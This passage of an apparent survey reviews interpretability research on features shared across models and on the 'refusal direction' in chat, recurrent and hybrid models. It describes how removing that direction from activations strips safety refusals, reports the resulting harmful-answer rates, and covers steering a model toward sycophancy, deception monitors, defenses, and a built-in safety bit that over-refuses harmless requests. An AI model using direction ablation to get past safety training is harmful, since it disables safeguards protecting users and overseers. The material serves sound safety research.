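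Steering with the features often worked better than steering comparable left-to-right models. On a score that combines the strength of the intended concept with fluency, the best result in layer 27 was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen2.5 7B, although Qwen was ahead in layer 14. The researchers steered Dream on each of 30 passes, so repetition may explain part of its advantage. They did not match features between Dream and Qwen, so it is unknown how many the two models share.

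### A newly trained model

A new model version often comes from a new pretraining run. *Towards Universality*, in which Wang and colleagues traced repeated pairs in Mamba, also measured what such a run does to the features, and compared this with the effect of a new architecture. The researchers trained dictionaries of 24,576 features for each layer of Pythia 160M. For each feature, they looked for the one whose activations correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens, and averaged these best correlations:

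| Compared with Pythia's dictionaries | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba 130M | 0.74 |

Retraining the dictionary alone accounts for much of the mismatch, and switching to Mamba adds only 0.02 to the mismatch from a new training run. However, the search in Mamba covered 24 layers instead of 12, so there were twice as many chances to find a good match. The two models also shared a tokenizer and training data, and a developer's next version may change either.

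*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models with different architectures. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models. It computes one set of feature activations from both models' activations on the same text, and each feature has one direction in model A and another in model B. If the direction in B has length zero, the feature belongs to A alone.

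A crosscoder uses one code to reconstruct both models' activations, so training favours features the models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, their crosscoder found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen, whereas an ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature of this kind. In a second comparison, it found a feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. On artificial data with known differences, reserving features recovered more of the real differences but usually also produced more false positives.

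Researchers can also use the shared features to transfer a steering direction from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the matching directions in Qwen. Adding the combined direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

### Mamba and Pythia in the September 2026 comparison

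A study from September 2026 reports an almost perfect match between Mamba and a transformer. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used the middle layers of Mamba 130M and Pythia 70M and recorded where each feature was active in 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each pair of features by the Jaccard similarity:

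$$J = \frac{\text{tokens where both are active}}{\text{tokens where at least one is active}}$$

For 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features, or 99.98%, the best partner in Pythia scored above 0.35, which the study counts as aligned.

That cut-off is low. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens and score 0.35, they share only 519 of those tokens. The best pair in the study scored 0.41. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-offs after seeing the range of scores, and they had no baseline from random pairs. A baseline matters because chance overlap depends on how often features are active. Two unrelated features each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance, while two active on 1% of tokens would score 0.005.

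Three features fell below the cut-off. The lowest, at 0.23, responded to slashes in web addresses. Another responded to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles. The third responded to a mix of slashes, hyphens and capitalized fragments of Spanish, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba uses features at document boundaries to reset its state, and that its limited memory forces unrelated formatting patterns into one feature.

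The dictionaries differed in size, which could explain both results. Pythia's had 32,768 features, so each Mamba feature had more candidates for a match. Mamba's had only 12,288, and a small dictionary may combine unrelated patterns in one feature. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for a comparison using dictionaries of the same size.

### Misspelt text

A dictionary can also become unreliable when the text changes, even if the model stays the same. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model and its dictionaries on simple children's stories without typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features became active in layer 6, and Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious.

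Typing errors also activated more features in Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions contained a typo, so the errors disturbed the model as well as the dictionary. If the extra features include a safety-relevant one, a harmless misspelt message will set off a false alarm. A sudden rise in the number of active features can serve as a warning that the input is unlike the training text. This warning works best with dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, since a TopK dictionary activates the same number of features for every token.

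### Shared features or lenient matching

Features might match across models because they reflect patterns in language and the training data that any good model has to learn. Or researchers may find matches too easily, since they pick the best of thousands of candidates and choose their own cut-off for what counts as a match.

The usual cosine test is sound for dictionaries of the same model. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, no feature had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Real partners were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates.

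Lenient matching explains much of the 99.98% in the September study, but it explains the *Towards Universality* results poorly, because the two models' individual neurons showed almost no similarity on the same measure. Still, Wang and colleagues noticed that the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Two models can agree on these just because both receive the same tokens. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

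A readable description is also not enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features recurred across seeds, but their automatic descriptions could still score well. An untrained model would also be a useful control when comparing architectures. If a Pythia feature matched one in a trained Mamba but none in an untrained Mamba, the match would reflect something both models had learned.

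The evidence therefore suggests that models share features for simple, common patterns, but it doesn't settle whether they share features for abstract concepts like deception. The features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in only one model concerned political narratives and refusals, which depend on choices that differ between developers. Safety-relevant features may thus be among the least likely to carry over from one model to another.

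### A deception feature labelled on last year's model

Suppose a laboratory labelled feature 4,071 in last year's dictionary "deception" and used it as a monitor. If this year's model is a fine-tuned version of last year's, the laboratory can probably keep using the dictionary, at least outside the deepest layers, after checking the label on new examples.

If the laboratory pretrains a new model, the old direction has no fixed meaning there, and feature 4,071 in a new dictionary will be unrelated. The laboratory can search the new dictionary for the old feature, but it may be missing or split into several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues note that frequent and clear features tend to recur across dictionaries, while rare ones vary. Deception is probably rare in the ordinary text used to train most dictionaries. Training several dictionaries and keeping the features that recur would help,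 but would take more compute. A crosscoder fitted to both models could transfer the label directly, but its bias toward shared features might pair the old feature with one that is only loosely related. In a model with several residual streams, the laboratory would also have to choose which vector the dictionary describes.

The new model could still deceive even if researchers found no deception feature. A dictionary is a simplified copy of the model's activations, and Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism missing from such a copy may still exist in the model.

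If the laboratory does find a candidate feature, it can compare that feature with a probe trained on labelled honest and deceptive answers. Cases where the probe responds strongly but the feature stays inactive would suggest that a narrower feature has absorbed part of the candidate's role. Ablating the candidate and steering with it would test whether it affects what the model writes. Since the laboratory already knows it is looking for deception, the probe may well be the better monitor, and the dictionary would be more useful for finding problems that nobody has labelled yet.

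## Refusal as a single direction in transformer chat models

Refusal is the best-known example of a safety behaviour that a single direction can control. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 open transformer chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one direction stopped most refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

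### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the request, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The direction $r$ is the average activation on the harmful requests minus the average on the harmless ones. Each combination of layer and token position gives a different $r$, so they tested them all on other requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

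The first causal test removed this direction from every layer and token while the model ran. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but without the direction they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. The second test added $r$ at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and they began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

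Arditi and colleagues also counted harmful answers to 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. In some runs, they included the model's default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message.

| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
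| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt matters so much for Llama 2 because it explicitly instructs the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the model can still follow this instruction without the refusal direction. If so, removing the direction disables a trained habit of refusing, but the model can still decline for other reasons.

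Removing the direction hardly changed the models' other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU without the direction and 79.9% with it. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the largest model of each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

### Representing harm and deciding to refuse

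The direction comes from contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so it could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, separated the two using requests that the models handled wrongly. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that a model accepted had activations close to those of other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests that the model accepted. The activations therefore mainly reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and whether the model is about to refuse at the later one. In Llama 2, the directions measured at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

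Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues distinguished their effects with a question. They described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a stronger representation of harm would have favored "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to make the model write words of refusal regardless of what they mean in context.

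How much the two directions differ depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions were most alike around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and nearly at right angles in late layers, and they saw a similar structure in five model families. They also found that activations could reveal harmful content while a model was generating it, even when the activations at the end of the request had not shown that the request was harmful.

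A monitor that probes for refusal would miss cases where a model recognizes a harmful request but answers it anyway, while a probe for harmfulness could still detect them. According to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a detector based on Qwen2's representation of harm correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier. The result also fits evidence from low-resource languages, where models failed to refuse harmful requests even though their activations distinguished those requests from harmless ones.

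### Independent directions for harmful requests

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues challenged the claim that there is only one refusal direction. They used gradient descent, rather than subtracting average activations, to search for directions that control refusal but have little effect on answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the new directions suppressed refusal about as well as removing Arditi's, and the drop in TruthfulQA score was 40% smaller on average.

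They then searched for whole cones of directions. A cone contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. In all the models they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions affected refusal, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension.

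A cone does not prove that there are several mechanisms. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are orthogonal, deleting $b_2$ from an activation leaves its component along $b_1$ unchanged, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation and may write less along $b_1$. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of indirect effect, so they looked for "representationally independent" directions, meaning that deleting either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

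Several directions met this stricter condition and still affected refusal much more than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of them together had a larger effect than deleting the average-difference direction, but deleting several average-difference directions from different layers did not. This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, though the number is uncertain. The search may have missed mechanisms that differ more because it used the same target answers for every direction.

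### Refusals for other reasons

Chat models also decline requests that are incomplete, beyond their abilities or outside their knowledge. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concerned safety or content policy, two missing abilities, and two unclear requests; one contained harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Most pairs of directions in Gemma 2 9B had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

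Yet steering with any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Without steering, the model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones in a 200-prompt test set. At the chosen steering strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences between directions, but weaker steering produced much the same trade-off. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left both rates at about 50%.

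The directions changed what the models said when they refused. Steering with the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person made the models stress that they were not human, and several safety directions made them mention illegality or harm.

Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing.

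| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Fitted on a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, unless the test prompts differed greatly. The last row is clearer: a direction fitted on varied refusals worked much better than one fitted on a single kind, so the choice of prompts strongly affects what researchers conclude from a removal test.

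Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety also overlap. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In a typical group, one prompt is about something fictional, which the model cannot know, another is about something real but sensitive, and the other two are similar prompts that the model should answer. In three models and a further-trained version of each, the average shift in activations from answerable prompts to ignorance refusals had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 with the shift to safety refusals.

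Son and colleagues then fitted probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes fitted on safety refusals were 80–86% accurate on ignorance refusals, but probes fitted on ignorance refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds separated most clearly in the last layers. There, the shared direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the two refusal directions distinguished legal and privacy terms from terms about uncertainty or availability. They call this "commit-then-specify", because the model first moves toward refusing and later represents the reason. They kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so borderline cases may look different.

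*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 1.7B, a late-layer probe for refusals due to ignorance also pointed toward words that open a refusal. The difference between average activations instead picked up the topics of the questions. Two studies of the same model can therefore find different "refusal directions" if they use different methods.

### How one lever can coexist with many directions

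Suppose a model's later layers use the first coordinate of a three-dimensional activation as a refusal score, and the model refuses if the score exceeds 3. Harmful requests move the activation along $(0.7, 0.714, 0)$, and unanswerable questions move it along $(0.7, 0, 0.714)$. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.49, a typical value in Joad's study. Adding ten times either vector raises the score by 7, so both cause refusal. The other two coordinates can affect the wording.

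Deleting the harmful-request direction from an activation of $(7, 0, 7.14)$, which belongs to an unanswerable question, lowers the score from 7 to 3.57, so the model still refuses. If there are 11 such directions, each with its own extra coordinate, their average keeps the shared part and mostly cancels the rest. Deleting that average brings the score to exactly zero for all 11 kinds of request. This would explain why steering worked with almost any direction, but removal worked well only with the mixed one.

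Joad and colleagues found evidence for such a shared part using sparse autoencoders. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were specific to particular topics or styles. For each set of prompts, the refusal-related features could largely reconstruct the original direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

A refusal threshold can explain Wollschläger's independent directions, which a shared coordinate does not. For example, three independent signals might each add 2 to the score on a harmful request, with the model refusing at 5 or above. Removing any one signal lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the model answers. Adding 5 along any one of them to a harmless request makes the model refuse. Each of the three directions would pass both of Arditi's tests, so a direction can be necessary and sufficient for refusal on the tested prompts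 without being the only one.

### How far the direction comes from the training recipe

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from successive stages of training. The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction estimated from its activations had almost no effect. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model refused nearly all the harmful test prompts, and removing the direction made it refuse fewer of them. Removal had a larger effect after the later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning, although the direction changed little.

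Post-training may partly strengthen a refusal mechanism that pretraining already produces. Joad and colleagues note that Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. Failing to find such a direction in a base model's own averages would not contradict this, because the averages may be too noisy to reveal a direction that still controls refusal.

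Labunets traces the concentration in one direction to the way training examples begin. Let $h$ be the final vector just before the answer, $u_v$ the unembedding row for token $v$, and $p_v$ the probability the model gives to it. If the example refusal starts with token $r$, a gradient step on that token pushes $h$ along

$$u_r - \sum_v p_v u_v$$

When nearly every refusal in the training data starts with "I", nearly every harmful request pushes $h$ in a similar direction. Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is 1 if all the vectors in a set lie along one line and higher if they spread out. For the opening tokens, the stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if 16 different openings are equally common. The model's activations on refused prompts had stable ranks of only about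 1 to 3.

To test the explanation, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared them at the point where each refused about 60% of the questions. Versions trained with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when one direction was removed. The experiment used one small model and did not test removing several directions at once. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

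The recipe also affects where researchers should look for refusal directions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes that in reasoning models, these directions can come from either the end of the prompt or the chain of thought. Measuring only at the end of the prompt could miss a decision made during reasoning.

### What the direction showed about shallow safety training

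Removing one direction stops many refusals but leaves general knowledge almost intact, so safety training cannot have removed these models' ability to give harmful answers, and mostly taught them when to decline. More specifically, Zhao found that the refusal direction changed the model's reply without changing its assessment of harm.

Qi and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness they called shallow safety alignment. Labunets's explanation connects this finding to the refusal direction, because repeated openings both put the refusal in the first tokens and concentrate its representation in few directions.

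Making a refusal's first word less likely does not always produce a harmful answer. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) studied models that take spoken input and found that removing one direction turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in one model and none in another. The evidence that a single direction controls refusal is strongest for text models like the 13 in Arditi's study, and it does not show that all safety training is equally shallow.

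### Longer refusals and training on activations

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, fine-tuned three chat models to give longer refusals. They used 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then the ethical reasons for it. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions to preserve helpfulness. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused before and after removal of the most effective direction.

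| Model | Original: before → after | Longer refusals: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

The new training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. After this training, removing a direction also did more damage to other abilities. Llama 2 lost a further 4.6 points on MMLU, and about 11% of its answers became incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more of the model's representations. Part of the gain may have other causes, because an incoherent answer can count as safe, and the comparison was with the original chat models rather than with models given the same amount of extra training on short refusals.

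In adversarial training on activations, developers disable a refusal direction during fine-tuning and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this to every refusal direction found so far, so that the model has to learn a new mechanism. In the threshold example above, the aim is to replace three signals of 2 with three signals of 5, any one of which would be enough for a refusal. The paper warns that the model may instead learn to refuse everything, so the training also includes harmless requests. It is hard to say which defence works best because each paper chose its own attacks to test against, as shown by the comparison in *INSEP* (2026), a newer defence.

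Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. The two directions became more similar in the trained layers. Averaged over four kinds of adversarial prompt, the rate of harmful answers fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B, and the models did not refuse harmless requests more often. This training could also make it harder to distinguish recognition of harm from refusal with probes.

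### A built-in safety bit

Developers can build a switch into the model instead of searching for a refusal direction after training. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) adds such a switch to Llama 3.2 1B. A new module halfway through the network reads the whole prompt and sets a safety bit, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The upper layers receive this bit along with other information.

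The module was first trained to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. The upper layers were then trained on 9,000 harmless prompts, each paired with a helpful answer when the bit was 1 and a short refusal when it was 0. Because the prompt was the same in both cases, the model had to rely on the bit to choose between the answers. The table shows results on XSTest, a benchmark whose safe prompts are written to resemble unsafe ones.

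| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 1B | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Bit set automatically | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The bit controls refusal almost perfectly in one direction, but the automatic classifier is far too cautious. It made the model refuse "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. On three sets of harmful questions, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 24.1% to 2.2%, though it was still about 20% for one combination of question set and prompt format. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 36.1% to 24.0%, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of mathematics in their training data.

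With the bit at 1, the model still refused 39% of unsafe prompts, so its original refusal mechanism remained alongside the new one. The bit therefore shows the new classifier's output, but not everything that could make the model refuse. Eleven of the 12 refusal templates used in training begin with "I", so if Labunets is right about repeated openings, the upper layers may have learned another concentrated refusal direction.

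An explicit bit has a practical advantage over a fitted direction because developers already know where it is. But anyone with access to the model's internals can also set it to 1, and Feng and colleagues say deployed systems would need to restrict access to the bit.

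## Refusal in recurrent, hybrid and diffusion models

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in transformers, but steering hardly affected refusal in the Mamba model that Paulo and colleagues tested, so it was unclear whether refusal works the same way without attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested this by transferring refusal directions from two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, into models of other designs: Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has only Mamba layers; RWKV-6 7B, which uses a different kind of recurrence; and Zamba2 7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention.

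### Why they fitted a rotation

Bosco and Srinivasan gave two models the same harmful and harmless prompts and fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's. Let the columns of $X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the activations of the source and target models. A flexible map is any matrix $W$ that makes

$$\lVert W X_s - X_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ from growing too large. A rotation $R$ minimizes $\lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert$ under the condition $R^\top R = I$, so it cannot stretch or flatten the space (strictly, this condition also allows reflections).

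A flexible map can make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose the target's activations on the fitting prompts vary only along its refusal direction, $(1, 0)$. The best $W$ then sends every source direction to a multiple of $(1, 0)$, including directions unrelated to refusal. A rotation preserves angles, so if it sends the source's refusal direction to $(1, 0)$, it sends any perpendicular direction to one perpendicular to $(1, 0)$. In practice, the flexible maps sent some random directions to vectors with a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction.

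The rotation works only if the researchers first rescale each coordinate in both models to the same spread, so the full mapping between models also stretches each coordinate separately. Without rescaling, the rotated directions from Llama and Mistral had cosine similarities of 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and removing them changed little. With rescaling, the similarity was 0.998.

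A probe for harmful requests, trained on Llama and rotated into Falcon-Mamba, reached an AUROC of 1.00, as did Falcon-Mamba's own probe. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation using different prompts for the two models, the transferred probe's AUROC fell to 0.33. They also left out one category of harm at a time when fitting the probes and the rotation. On the hardest category, discrimination, the transferred probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78.

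The probe results show that both models separate harmful from harmless requests in much the same way, including for kinds of harm that were not used to fit the map. They provide little evidence about whether the rest of the models' activation spaces match. A rotation can turn any single direction onto any other, and pairs of harmful and harmless prompts determine which directions it matches. A transferred probe that coincided with the target's own probe would make the same mistakes, so it would follow the target's strengths and weaknesses across categories perfectly. Bosco and Srinivasan argue, however, that a map that had merely found the target's own refusal direction could not follow them.

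### Removing the rotated direction

Changing the models' behaviour gives stronger evidence. Bosco and Srinivasan removed the rotated refusal direction while the target model responded to harmful requests, and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, to judge the responses. As a control, they mapped a random direction in the same way, made it perpendicular to the target's refusal direction and removed that instead. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful response.

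| Target, and where they removed the direction | Source | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, output of the recurrent part | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
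| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Falcon-Mamba gives the clearest result. Removing its own direction gave 41.5%, the rotated direction had a slightly larger effect, and the random direction had none. All the answers stayed coherent, so the classifier was not misclassifying broken text as harmful.

In RWKV-6, even removing a random direction raised the rate to 32.3%, which suggests that much of the increase came from disturbing the model. Two people who checked a small sample found a wider gap than the classifier did, judging 60.7% of 28 answers harmful after the refusal direction was removed but only 5.9% of 17 after the random one was removed.

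Zamba2 has attention in only 13 of its 81 layers, which share two sets of weights. Bosco and Srinivasan estimate that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, summed over the layers, is 6.9 times as large in the Mamba outputs as in the attention outputs. This could explain why removal worked so much better at the Mamba outputs. But the comparison is uneven, because they tuned the strength of removal for the Mamba outputs and reused a setting from another experiment for attention. With a weaker setting at the Mamba outputs, the rates were 60.0% for the refusal direction and 5.0% for the random one, so the effect there does not depend on the exact strength.

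The evidence that rotations can transfer refusal directions is mainly for transfer from transformers to other designs. When Bosco and Srinivasan rotated Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral and removed it there, the classifier labeled 92.5% of the answers harmful, but only 3.0% were coherent. Flexible maps transferred the direction from Falcon-Mamba to both transformers, with much larger effects than the random control.

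### Where to estimate the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan claim that researchers should estimate the refusal direction from the vector a layer adds to the residual stream, $F_l$ in $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l$, rather than from the residual stream itself, as is usual.

They tested this by steering models toward refusal on adversarial prompts, which got harmful answers about 98% of the time without steering. They added vectors of the same length in each model and varied where they estimated the direction and where they added it.

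| Estimated from | Added to | Harmful answers, Falcon-Mamba | Harmful answers, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh output | fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| fresh output | stream | 6% | 23% |
| stream | stream | 100% | 48% |

Where they added the vector made little difference, and in Falcon-Mamba it could make none, because $x_l + (F_l + \alpha v)$ equals $(x_l + F_l) + \alpha v$. The estimate of the vector mattered much more. The 100% in the last row mostly reflects broken, repetitive text that the classifier counted as harmful.

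One possible explanation is that the stream adds up everything earlier layers wrote, including differences in topic and style. In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate control refusal and the second represent the topic. Suppose a late layer's output differs between harmful and harmless prompts by $(1, 0.2)$, and earlier layers have together contributed a difference of $(1, 3)$, so the total difference in the stream is $(2, 3.2)$. Adding a vector of length 5 along the layer's own direction raises refusal by 4.9 and shifts the topic by 1.0. Adding one of the same length along the stream's direction raises refusal by only 2.7 and shifts the topic by 4.2, which could derail the text before the model refuses.

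The claim is hard to reconcile with earlier successes. Arditi and colleagues estimated directions in the residual stream that controlled refusal in all 13 transformers they tested. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) follows the same procedure and reports strong performance on refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) also uses the residual stream, at the end of either the instruction or the model's written reasoning.

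Some of Bosco and Srinivasan's own results also count against a strict version of the claim. In Llama, they added a direction estimated in the stream. When the added vector was 5% as long as the stream's activation, harmful answers fell from 27.5% to 7.5% and all the text stayed coherent, but at 15% none of the text was coherent. The directions they rotated into RWKV-6 and Zamba2 also came from Llama's stream, and removing them changed refusal in both models.

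Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tokens. Arditi and colleagues selected the most effective token after the request, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan seem to have averaged activations over the prompt, which could mix harmfulness with the decision to refuse. The safest reading is that a direction from a fresh output works across a wider range of steering strengths, while one from the residual stream can work if researchers choose the token and strength carefully.

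A direction from the feed-forward output also worked in both transformers, so the fresh output need not come from the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. In Mistral, this direction reduced harmful answers from 100% to zero. If the advice to use fresh output holds in newer designs, it would help with models that have several residual streams, because each of their layers still produces one output vector.

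RWKV-6 does not fit this account. Adding a vector to the stream left the rate of harmful answers unchanged at 47.5%, even though the vector was four times as long as the stream's activation. Adding a far smaller vector to the recurrent part's output lowered the rate to 17.5%. Both vectors end up in the same stream, so the larger one should have changed something. One possible explanation is that the code applied it incorrectly.

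In Mamba, harmfulness is easiest to read from the step size $\Delta_t$, which sets how strongly each token overwrites the state, but the step size does not control refusal. A probe on $\Delta_t$ scored 0.95 on prompts matched for wording, compared with 0.79 for the write vector $B_t$ and 0.78 for the read vector $C_t$. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size with a constant, Falcon-Mamba refused 95.8% of harmful requests, up from 91.7%. A probe on the layer's output also worked as well as before, so the information must reach the output by other routes.

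### Carrying a direction over when labels are scarce

A laboratory with a new model can usually estimate a refusal direction from scratch, so transferring one from another model is useful only if it needs fewer labels or gives a better detector. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two approaches in Falcon-Mamba, using the same 4 to 64 labelled prompts either to compute a new direction or to fit a flexible map that carried over a direction from Llama. They tested both on a category of harm that was missing from the labelled prompts.

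The transferred direction did better at every number of labelled prompts tested. With 64 prompts and a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless requests, it caught 74.2% of the harmful ones, compared with 62.8% for the new direction. Llama's direction had the advantage of coming from many more labels, as it would for a laboratory that had studied its old model thoroughly. Transfer gave no benefit on familiar categories, where four labelled prompts were enough for a perfect score with either direction. In this experiment, on one pair of models, the benefit was therefore wider coverage of harms that the new labels missed.

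### Different architectures, similar recipes

All the models in the table have about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers trained them on broadly similar text and probably taught them to refuse with similar examples, so the comparison varies the architecture but not the training. Labunets proposes that repeated openings in the training answers concentrate refusal in one direction. If so, models trained on such answers could all develop one strong direction, whatever kind of layer they use.

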